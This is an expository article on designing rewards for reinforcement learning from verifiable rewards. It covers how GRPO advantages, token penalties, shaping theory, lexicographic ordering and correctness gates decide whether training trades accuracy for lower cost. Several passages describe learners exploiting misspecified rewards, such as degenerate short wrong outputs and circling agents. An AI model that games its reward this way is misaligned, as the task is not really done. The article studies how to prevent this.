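# Combining correctness with secondary costs in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

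## Verifiable rewards and the costs added to them

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to improve reasoning, and reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer.

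Those words cost money and take time to generate. Developers therefore often add a penalty to the reward for each token (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), for running time, or for calls to outside tools such as search engines. Some add a safety rule. They usually want these additions to matter only after correctness, since a wrong answer is of little use however efficiently the model produced it. Whether training preserves that priority depends on the calculation that turns rewards into changes in the model.

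### From a prompt to an update

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards gets its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models. Until then, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, scores each response. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple checking function. A response earns a fixed reward if the function can confirm that it is correct, and 0 if not.

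The verifier is the function that checks whether a response is correct. For mathematics, *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 when the answer is equivalent to a reference answer, allowing for some differences in formatting, and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier is a suite of unit tests. "Correct" therefore means "accepted by the verifier", so a faulty program that passes weak tests counts as correct. Many tasks have no such checker. *Soft-SVeRL* gives the example of a prompt that requires three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel". Its method has a language model judge each requirement separately, so a response that meets two of them earns 2/3. Strict priority for correctness requires a clear division between correct and incorrect responses, which graded rewards of this kind blur.

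In each round of RLVR, the model being trained, called the policy, samples a group of responses to a prompt. The responses differ because sampling is random. The verifier scores each one, and the training algorithm then determines which responses to make more likely and by how much.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, makes that decision by comparing the responses with each other. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trained an extra network to estimate how well the policy could expect to do. GRPO drops that network, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains, and uses the group's own average instead. The advantage of response i is

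Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the policy writes six responses and the verifier accepts three. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size G. The sample standard deviation divides by G − 1 and is 0.548 here, which would give advantages of +0.91 and −0.91. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which it uses, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the convention among the things the estimate depends on. Within a group, the choice rescales all the advantages by the same factor, so it cannot change their signs or order. Later worked examples also use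 the population version.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantages depend only on q, the fraction of the group that is correct. A correct response gets √((1 − q)/q) and an incorrect one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). For six responses:

| Correct responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.37 | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.47 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
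| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.47 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.37 | +0.45 | −2.24 |

A rare success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure on an easy one gets a large negative advantage. If all six responses are correct, or all six are wrong, the standard deviation is zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by using a small floor (*OR Else*) or adding a small constant. Since every reward equals the mean, every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. If a cost makes the rewards of correct responses differ, the advantages are no longer all zero, and the division can magnify a trivial difference in length.

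The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to change any probability by much in one step. *DeepSeekMath* assigns a response's advantage to every token in it, so in a correct solution the decisive step and a redundant check of that step receive the same advantage.

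The original GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, scored outputs with a learned reward model, so it was not quite RLVR. It sampled 64 outputs per question, each limited to 1,024 tokens. RLVR kept the group comparison but replaced the reward model with a verifier.

### What correctness leaves open

If a 500-token solution and a 15,000-token solution to the same problem are both correct, the verifier gives each a reward of 1. In a group of six solutions with three correct, both get an advantage of +1, so nothing in the objective favours the shorter one.

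*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a general form of this. The RLVR objective for a prompt equals the total probability that the policy places on correct responses, so any policy that places all its probability there maximizes the objective, however it divides that probability among them. A policy that always writes the 15,000-token solution therefore scores the same as one that always writes the 500-token solution.

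However, training favors the more probable of two correct solutions. The policy samples it more often, so it gets more of the positive updates, and Lochab and colleagues show that the expected gap in probability between the two widens at every step. A solution with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight samples, and a solution that never appears gets no positive update. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, GRPO ended with nearly all the probability on the output that was most likely at the start. When the three started with equal probability, GRPO concentrated on an arbitrary one.

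Lochab and colleagues focus on diversity, and the solutions in their argument represent different lines of reasoning. The argument doesn't depend on how the solutions differ, so it should also apply to length. If a model initially tends to write long-winded proofs that happen to be right, rewarding correctness alone does not discourage this tendency and may well reinforce it. Lochab and colleagues add a second signal, a penalty on uneven probabilities among the correct responses. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the penalty raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries by up to 10 percentage points in tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on a single try stayed competitive.

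Longer responses cost more, both in use and in training. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the 500-token solution costs 2 cents and the 15,000-token solution costs 60 cents. In training, a group of 64 responses at *DeepSeekMath*'s length limit totals about 66,000 tokens per question, compared with 960,000 at 15,000 tokens per response.

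Models with equal scores can differ widely in token use and cost. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks. Astra used 27,000 output tokens and cost $3.26 per task, while Fable used 78,000 and cost $7.63. Two months later GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from Sol's token price, which is a fifth of Astra's, and so can't be attributed to a training reward.

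Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's November model took 44.1 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the same index, where the median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes. Over the whole index, the model wrote 275 million output tokens, against a median of 72.8 million, and read 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times what it wrote. A penalty on output tokens therefore covers only part of the expense of multi-step work, which is one reason to penalize tool calls or turns too.

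Some of this length is useful. Fable 5.2 ranked last of 73 models on cost but first of 74 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose with every step up in its effort setting, from $0.82 a task to $3.26. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey the evidence that some of it is unnecessary. They describe "overthinking", in which models produce long and redundant reasoning even for trivial questions, and report that very long reasoning does not consistently improve accuracy. One study they cite found that, in most cases, the first solution in a response is already right and later rounds of checking add little. The best length varies with the task. Users notice the delay, but delay depends on the hardware and the serving software, so most of the research counts tokens.

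A developer who wants the useful tokens without the redundant ones has an obvious first move, which is to subtract a charge from the reward:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens,

where λ is the coefficient, the weight on the cost. With λ at 1 per 100,000 tokens, the short correct solution earns 0.995 and the long one 0.85. The objective now separates them.

### Shaping, and why a cost is something else

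Adding terms to a reward is an old practice in reinforcement learning. Reward shaping gives a learner additional rewards during training to guide it towards good behaviour, usually because the real reward comes late or seldom. These additional rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour, a problem as old as the practice. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth earns 1 point per pair of steps indefinitely, and the best policy is never to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in an experiment in 1998. They rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish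 it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper on which Klassen was lecturing, worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For a move from state s to state s′ the learner receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

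where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the bicycle's case this means that a step forward still gains 3 points, but a step back now loses 3, and a round trip gains nothing.

The guarantee rests on a cancellation. Take γ = 1 and follow a learner through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃. The extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

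Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If every path ends in the same final state, and that state has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does along the way. Every policy's score from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best and a nearly optimal one remains nearly optimal. When γ is below 1, discounting makes the same terms cancel. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts from different initial value estimates. Ng, Harada and Russell found that this kind of shaping could cut learning time substantially.

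For a language model, the starting state is the prompt and each new token leads to a new state. Potential-based terms would therefore add the same constant to the total reward of every response in a group. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant and leaves the advantages unchanged.

A token penalty has no net effect under this scheme. If the potential is −λ times the number of tokens written so far, each new token reduces the reward by λ, as intended. But the final state must have potential 0 for every response, so the step that ends the response raises the potential from −λ × tokens to 0 and cancels the whole penalty. With λ = 1/100,000, the long solution loses 0.15 along the way and regains 0.15 at the end, while the short one loses and regains 0.005. Both finish with a total reward of 1, so the shorter solution is no longer preferred.

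This is unavoidable because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a cost penalty is meant to change it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse result that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal.

A token penalty can lower accuracy if its weight, λ, is too high. Suppose a model can attempt a type of problem briefly, with 500 tokens and a 60% chance of being right, or at length, with 15,000 tokens and a 90% chance. At λ = 1 per 100,000, the brief approach earns 0.595 on average and the long one 0.75, so training favours the long one. At 3 per 100,000, the averages are 0.585 and 0.45, so training favours the brief approach and accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. The switch happens at about 2.07 per 100,000. This threshold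 depends on how much the extra tokens improve accuracy on each problem, which a developer seldom knows before training starts.

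## What it means to put correctness first

A length penalty of 3 per 100,000 tokens reduced the model's accuracy by 30 points. Under that penalty, a correct 15,000-token solution still earns 0.55, and a wrong solution of any length earns less than 0. A developer can therefore put correctness first by rewarding every correct response more than every incorrect one, yet training can still favour a less accurate approach.

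### Three levels of order

Response-level order holds when every correct response receives a higher reward than every incorrect one. Update-level order holds when training never makes a correct response less likely because of its secondary cost. Policy-level order holds when a more accurate policy always scores higher than a less accurate one, regardless of their secondary costs.

Response-level order is the easiest to guarantee, since it depends only on the largest and smallest values the reward can take. *Think When You Need* (2025), which trains models to shorten their reasoning, requires as a design assumption that the lowest reward for a correct answer exceed the highest for an incorrect one. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, check this condition for a reward with eight components. A wrong answer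 can earn at most 0.25 for its format and function signatures, 0.45 for code that runs and passes tests, and 0.75 if the program's output matches the stated answer, for a total of 1.45. A correct answer in a valid format earns at least 1.60. They add that this orders the total rewards but guarantees nothing about the advantages.

Advantages can behave differently from rewards because GRPO compares each response with its group. Suppose all six responses to an easy problem are correct, five with a cost of 0.2 and the sixth with a cost of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With a cost coefficient of 0.1, the first five get a reward of 0.98 and the sixth gets 0.91. The mean is 0.968 and the standard deviation is 0.026, so the sixth response has an advantage of −2.24. A single wrong response in a group of six would have the same advantage under a correctness-only reward, so the update pushes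 this correct response down as hard as it would push down that wrong one.

A length penalty can give a correct response a negative advantage even when the group contains wrong responses. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which the penalty moves a correct response's advantage from 1 to −0.17. With rewards of 0 and 1, the starting value of 1 means that half the group was wrong. Accuracy does not suffer if the lost probability goes to shorter correct solutions, but the update does not ensure this.

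In *OrderGrad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on the reward correctness − 0.2 × length/3,072, where 3,072 tokens was the maximum length. Every correct response earned at least 0.8 and every wrong one at most 0, but the model still performed poorly and collapsed into degenerate short outputs. One likely cause is the problems on which the whole group fails. The rewards for those responses differ only by length, so the shortest wrong answer gets the largest advantage.

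Policy-level order can fail even if the updates follow the average reward perfectly. Policy A is 80% accurate at a mean cost of 0.9, and policy B is 78% accurate at a mean cost of 0.2. The coefficient is again 0.1. The last column applies the cost only to correct responses and assumes that cost is independent of correctness.

| | Accuracy | Mean cost | Score if every response pays | Score if only correct responses pay |
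|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 0.9 | 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71 | 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.728 |
| Policy B | 78% | 0.2 | 0.78 − 0.02 = 0.76 | 0.78 × 0.98 = 0.764 |

The less accurate policy, B, has the higher average in both cases, even though a correct response always scores at least 0.9 more than an incorrect one. That margin applies only to the net 2 problems in 100 that A solves and B doesn't, so it adds about 0.02 to A's average. The difference in cost applies to all 100 problems and lowers A's average by 0.07.

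### The coefficient as an exchange rate

The weighted sum, reward = correctness − λ × cost, sets how much accuracy a model can give up in exchange for a lower cost. If cost is scaled from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, cutting the cost from its maximum to zero offsets a 10-percentage-point loss in accuracy. If cost is measured in tokens and λ = 1 per 100,000 tokens, saving 14,500 tokens offsets a loss of 14.5 points. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens cost $4, so this λ implies that a correct answer is worth $4. A developer whose users lose $400 from a wrong answer should set λ a hundred times lower.

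The largest coefficient that keeps response-level order follows from the worst case. Let the cost lie between 0 and C. The least rewarded correct response costs C and earns 1 − λC, and the best rewarded incorrect response costs nothing and earns 0. The order holds if 1 − λC > 0, that is, if

λ < 1/C.

The same bound applies if only correct responses are penalized, because incorrect responses then earn 0. With a limit of 15,000 tokens, λ must stay below 1/15,000, or about 6.67 × 10⁻⁵. If the penalized quantity has no upper limit, as with running time without a timeout, no positive λ guarantees that correct responses score higher than incorrect ones.

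For policies, the average reward is p − λc, where p is the accuracy and c the mean cost. The more accurate policy A beats the cheaper policy B if

λ < (p_A − p_B)/(c_A − c_B) = 0.02/0.7 ≈ 0.029.

If the penalty applies only to correct responses, the average reward becomes p(1 − λc) and the bound on the coefficient rises slightly, to 0.02/(0.80 × 0.9 − 0.78 × 0.2) ≈ 0.035. Requiring only that every correct response score above every wrong one would allow any coefficient below 1. The same formula applies to the earlier choice between 500 and 15,000 tokens, where training switched to the brief approach at 0.3/14,500, or 2.07 per 100,000. Any coefficient between 2.07 and 6.67 per 100,000 keeps every correct response above every wrong one but still leads training to give up the 30 points of accuracy.

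A developer can compute the response-level bound before training, because it depends only on the range of the cost. The policy-level bound depends on the accuracy gap between two policies. If A led B by 0.1 points instead of 2, λ would have to be below 0.0014. Because accuracy is a probability and varies continuously, the gap can be arbitrarily small, so every positive λ fails for some pair of policies. On a finite test, however, measured accuracy moves in fixed steps. With 500 problems and one answer each, the step is 0.2 points, so a λ below 0.002 never overturns a difference in the score.

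### Strict priority has no single number

A developer who would not give up any accuracy to reduce cost has a lexicographic preference, named after dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A policy with accuracy p and cost c is better than one with accuracy p′ and cost c′ if p > p′, or if p = p′ and c < c′. If policy A is more accurate than policy B, A is better even if B has zero cost.

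Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a preference that ranks options by one continuous quantity and uses a second only to break ties. No formula that combines accuracy and cost into one number, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can therefore represent a preference that puts accuracy first in this way. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof that carries over to policies. Suppose that such a utility function u exists, and take two cost levels, low and high. For every accuracy a, u(a, low) is greater than u(a, high), so there is an interval of numbers between the two. For any higher accuracy b, u(b, high) is greater than u(a, low), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. Every interval contains a rational number, and the intervals do not overlap, so each accuracy has its own rational number. But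 there are uncountably many accuracies between 0 and 1 and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the failure to one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The continuity axiom requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is as good as q. Let p be a correct 500-token solution, q a correct 15,000-token solution and r a wrong 500-token solution. Under the weighted sum with λ at 1 per 100,000 tokens, a gamble with a 14.5% chance of r is as good as q. Under strict priority no gamble is as good as q, because any chance of r makes the gamble worse than q, and with no chance of r the gamble is just p, which is better. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other axioms still have a utility, but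 it is a list of numbers compared in order.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a task as a ranking of all policies and prove that a single reward can express a ranking by several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a fixed weighting of them. Lexicographic order does not amount to a fixed weighting, apart from degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree. The theorem covers any reward, so a reward that penalizes only correct responses cannot express lexicographic order either.

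The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, some reward would always work. Skalse and Abate reject that weaker standard because training in complex environments seldom reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This clearly applies to RLVR, where developers stop training after a limited number of steps and always choose between imperfect policies such as A and B.

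### Thresholds and stages

Lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate instead of combining them into a single reward. This is difficult in practice because the second objective matters only in a tie, and exact ties in accuracy almost never happen.

Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, create ties with a threshold. In their example, a hungry ass stands between two plates of food, and a thief may empty either plate while the ass is at the other. The ass must eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. They cap the value of eating at the amount needed for survival, so all policies that keep the ass alive tie, and the one that loses the fewest plates wins. If accuracy is capped in the same way at 78%, A and B tie and B wins on cost, but if the cap is 80%, A wins.

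The cap complicates learning because many algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. A capped total cannot be computed this way, because how much more reward counts depends on how much the agent has already collected. Gabor and colleagues used an approximation and warned that it could miss the best solutions. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few later methods as heuristics without guarantees for the same reason, and notes that some never reach the goal. GRPO does not estimate the value of intermediate states, so this obstacle matters less for RLVR than the choice of threshold.

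Stages avoid the need to name a threshold in advance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, optimize the first objective, record the level k₁ that it reaches, and then solve

maximize K₂ subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ,

where K₁ and K₂ measure performance on the two objectives and τ is a small tolerance. A multiplier that adjusts itself during training enforces the constraint. In practice the stages run at the same time, with slower learning rates for the lower priorities. If the first stage ends at A's 80%, a tolerance of 1 point excludes B and a tolerance of 3 points admits it. A tolerance differs from a coefficient in that it limits the total loss. With τ at 1 point, no saving can buy a second point of accuracy, whereas under a weighted sum a large enough saving can buy any amount.

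Skalse and colleagues also give a version that works decision by decision. It keeps the actions whose estimated value on the first objective is within τ of the best, then picks the one among them that is best on the second. They prove that it reaches a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions, which is generally unknown beforehand. For larger τ, the loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100τ, so a small tolerance per decision can add up to a much larger loss over a long sequence.

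These guarantees apply to the policy that training eventually approaches, and do not protect the first objective during training. In an experiment in a grid world with unsafe squares, the decision-by-decision method was the safest one tested but earned no reward. In a simulated traffic intersection, no method reduced collisions much below the level of a random driver, but the lexicographic methods still improved on their second objective, which was reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. In RLVR, the equivalent would be a model learning to give short wrong answers to problems that are too hard for it.

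Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply the idea to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. They train specialist models, one for correctness and sound reasoning and another for conciseness, and then train a student model to imitate them. The correctness specialist corrects the student's solution if it is wrong or poorly reasoned. The conciseness specialist corrects it if it is correct and well reasoned but long compared with others in its group. A solution that passes every check stays as it is. A further step removes any part of a correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

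The student's accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 71.1% to 74.5%, matching the specialist's, and it gained 47% of the conciseness specialist's improvement. When Jang and colleagues assigned the specialists at random, the student kept only 30% of the accuracy gain, so much of that gain depended on the order of the checks. They describe the method as a local heuristic rather than a guarantee. With four specialists and five ranked objectives, accuracy rose to 74.8%, but two lower-ranked objectives, verification and efficiency, ended slightly below where they had started. Strict priority can leave the lower objectives with little training.

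*SPA* (2025) also approximates lexicographic order, but does so by selecting training pairs in which the preferred response is better by both measures. A short wrong answer can therefore never be preferred to a long correct one in the training data.

### Whether to give up a little accuracy

All these methods except the strictest allow some loss of correctness, and there is a good case for allowing it. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026), a study of tuning systems built from several language-model calls, notes that gaining one point of accuracy at three times the cost can be the wrong choice for a user with a limited budget. Its method produces several configurations using different exchange rates between accuracy and cost, measures each one and lets the user choose. A is 2 points more accurate than B but costs 4.5 times as much, and many users would choose B.

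The difference in accuracy may also be too small to measure. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two policies for sending queries to different language models. They differed by 3 correct answers in 294, about 1%, which was within the variation between repeated runs. The less accurate policy cost about 84% less. A developer who gave correctness strict priority would still choose the more expensive policy, even though its advantage in accuracy might not be real.

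Using B's savings for more attempts can sometimes recover the lost accuracy. Four attempts by B cost 0.8, less than one attempt by A. If the verifier is available when the model is in use, as it is for code with tests, the system can keep an attempt that passes. If errors were independent, all four attempts would fail only 0.2% of the time. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the gain would be smaller, but B needs to recover only 2 points.

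In some tasks, the "secondary" quantity is the main goal. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. A correct program earns a reward of 0.3 plus its speed-up over a baseline. With 1.0 instead of 0.3, the model concentrated on correct programs and explored faster ones less.

The first argument against trading correctness for other goals is that a small trade can easily become a large one. Jang and colleagues object that fixed weights are "compensatory", meaning that enough improvement in a lesser objective can make up for damage to a more important one. With equal weights on correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness, their model's average response fell from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and its accuracy from 71.1% to 55.9%. With weights of 25 to 1 in favour of correctness, accuracy was 70.0%, still slightly below the start. In *When Rewards Disagree* (2026),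 a study of reasoning about videos, a mild length weight cut responses from 1,180 tokens to 931 with no loss of accuracy, but four times that weight lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Some shortening may therefore be harmless, but the reward doesn't show where further shortening starts to reduce accuracy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats every added reward term as something to calibrate, since too large a weight can displace the main objective.

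Developers also know the price of a token better than the harm from a wrong answer, because the price is public and the harm depends on who relies on the answer and for what. Small losses in accuracy compound when a task needs many correct steps in a row. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time, and at 97% per step it succeeds 22% of the time. A 2-point loss that looks harmless on single questions would therefore make an agent fail most such tasks.

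Tolerances can also accumulate. If each new version of a model may be 1 point less accurate than the last, ten versions can lose 10 points. Minimizing cost subject to a fixed accuracy floor, such as 79%, prevents that drift. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward expresses this ranking either, so it needs a constraint. The floor also permits a solution that strict priority would exclude. Sending half the prompts to A and half to B gives exactly 79% accuracy at a mean cost of 0.55, well below A's 0.9. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize in this way, whereas under lexicographic order a deterministic policy is always enough. They also concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

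## Rewarding efficiency only when the answer is correct

A weighted sum rewards efficiency in every response, so a model can increase its reward by making wrong answers shorter or faster. Gating prevents this by counting efficiency only if the verifier accepts the answer. Gates differ mainly in how they treat correct but slow responses.

### Four ways to combine the signals

Let e be an efficiency score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares additive, two-gate and collapsed rewards. Other groups multiply correctness by e.

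| Composition | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Additive blend | 1 + w × e | w × e |
| Two-gate | a + (1 − a) × e | −1 |
| Multiplicative | e | 0 |
| Collapsed | 1 if e ≥ t, otherwise −1 | −1 |

Here w is the weight on efficiency, a is the lowest reward a correct response can get, and t is the efficiency it must reach. The collapsed reward treats a correct but slow response as a failure.

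Suppose a group contains one response of each kind, with e = 0.8 for the fast ones and e = 0.2 for the slow ones. The table gives each reward and, in brackets, that reward minus the group mean, which has the same sign as the advantage.

| Response | Additive, w = 0.5 | Two-gate, a = 0 | Multiplicative | Collapsed, t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fast | 1.4 (+0.65) | 0.8 (+1.05) | 0.8 (+0.55) | 1 (+1.5) |
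| Correct, slow | 1.1 (+0.35) | 0.2 (+0.45) | 0.2 (−0.05) | −1 (−0.5) |
| Wrong, fast | 0.4 (−0.35) | −1 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.25) | −1 (−0.5) |
| Wrong, slow | 0.1 (−0.65) | −1 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.25) | −1 (−0.5) |

Under the additive blend, every correct response still earns more than every wrong one, but the update penalizes the fast wrong response only about half as much as the slow one. If all four responses were wrong, the update would make the fast ones more likely. The gated rewards give every wrong response the same score.

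Even with a gate, a correct response can become less likely. The multiplicative reward for the slow correct response is 0.2, just below the group mean of 0.25, so the update makes that response slightly less likely. The collapsed reward lowers its probability as much as that of a wrong response. Under the two-gate reward, its reward stays above the mean here because the wrong responses earn −1 and lower the mean, but it could fall below the mean in a group where most responses are correct.

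The two-gate reward is equivalent to a product with a narrower range, because adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. After this shift, a wrong response earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 + a + (1 − a) × e, which lies between 1 + a and 2. The slowest correct response therefore earns at least half of the maximum reward, whereas with a plain product its reward can fall to 0.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove a similar equivalence for length penalties. Let P be a negative number whose magnitude grows with response length. If the penalty λP applies only to correct responses, a correct response earns 1 + λP and a wrong one earns 0. Multiplying correctness by 1 + λP gives the same rewards. Their own factor is 1/(1 + α × length/mean length of the group), so with α = 0.5 a correct solution of average length keeps two thirds of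 its reward and one twice as long keeps half. They also trained models with a sum that penalized wrong responses too. At every coefficient they tried, responses shortened rapidly and performance fell badly, while models trained with the product kept improving. Given the equivalence, the benefit must come from penalizing only correct responses, since multiplication adds nothing else when correctness is 0 or 1.

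Some rewards give the bonus for short responses only to correct answers but penalize long responses whether or not they are correct. *ERR+* (2026) does this by comparing each response's length with its group's average, so wrong answers still differ in reward when some are longer than average. Li and colleagues tried a similar reward from Kimi k1.5, and training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to not fully restricting the length term to correct answers.

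Even when incorrect responses earn no reward, a policy can trade accuracy for efficiency. Under the multiplicative reward, a policy's average reward is its accuracy times the average efficiency of its correct responses, so doubling that efficiency makes up for halving the accuracy. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply correctness by a score for resembling human work, and cite the lack of a coefficient as an advantage. But the scale of the score still determines how much accuracy a policy can trade for a higher score, even if the developer didn't intend that tradeoff.

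The earlier policies A (80% accurate, mean cost 0.9) and B (78% accurate, mean cost 0.2) show how steep the rate can be. With efficiency defined as 1 minus cost, the multiplicative reward averages 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A and 0.78 × 0.8 = 0.62 for B. The two-gate reward with a = 0 also favours B, averaging 0.40 for B and −0.12 for A. Under the two-gate reward, A averages more than B only if the minimum reward for a correct response is above about 0.93, which leaves efficiency a range of 0.07.

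The weights inside a gate can have the same effect. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models that reason about images as well as text, gives 0.25 for a correct final answer and, only if the answer is correct, up to 0.86 more for reasoning that matches reference steps. Ignoring a small format bonus, a model that is always correct but never matches a step would average 0.25, while one that is correct 30% of the time and always matches would average 0.33.

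### A comparison on fast programs

Chambon and colleagues tested most of these compositions on the same task. Their models write programs for competitive-programming problems in a single attempt, without running them first. The dataset has 1,000 training problems and 302 test problems. Each problem has ordinary correctness tests and a set of larger tests on which slow programs take noticeably longer. A program that gives a wrong output on a larger test counts as incorrect, but one that only runs out of time does not.

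The main metric compares each program with human solutions to the same problem. A program counts towards the score p₃₀ if it is correct and ranks among the fastest 30% of those solutions. The score p₁₀₀ has no speed requirement, so it measures only correctness. Both are pass@1 scores, meaning the share of problems solved by a single sampled response. Chambon and colleagues estimate them from 20 samples per problem.

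The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps. The speed signal is the program's average rank against the human solutions. The binary versions depend only on whether that rank is in the top 30%, while the continuous ones use the rank itself.

| Reward | Correct (p₁₀₀) | Correct and fast (p₃₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, with the larger tests | 46.9% | 9.3% |
| Collapsed, binary | 46.2% | 19.1% |
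| Two-gate, binary | 47.6% | 17.8% |
| Two-gate, continuous, 0 to 1 if correct | 47.6% | 12.7% |
| Two-gate, continuous, 0.5 to 1 if correct | 46.4% | 10.4% |
| Additive, binary | 35.8% | 15.1% |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks, binary | 30.3% | 13.6% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The collapsed and binary two-gate rewards roughly doubled the share of fast correct programs without a clear loss of correctness. The additive reward lowered correctness by 11 points and still produced fewer fast correct programs than either of them. Rewarding speed alone ruined the policy, probably because the fastest program is one that does nothing.

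The choice between the collapsed and two-gate rewards is less clear. The collapsed reward is 1.4 points worse on correctness and 1.3 points better on p₃₀, but both differences could be due to variation between training runs. Chambon and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that the 95% margin of error for a single run is ±1.4 points for correctness and ±1.1 for p₃₀. A difference between two runs therefore has to exceed about 2.0 points on correctness, or 1.6 on p₃₀, to be distinguished from that variation.

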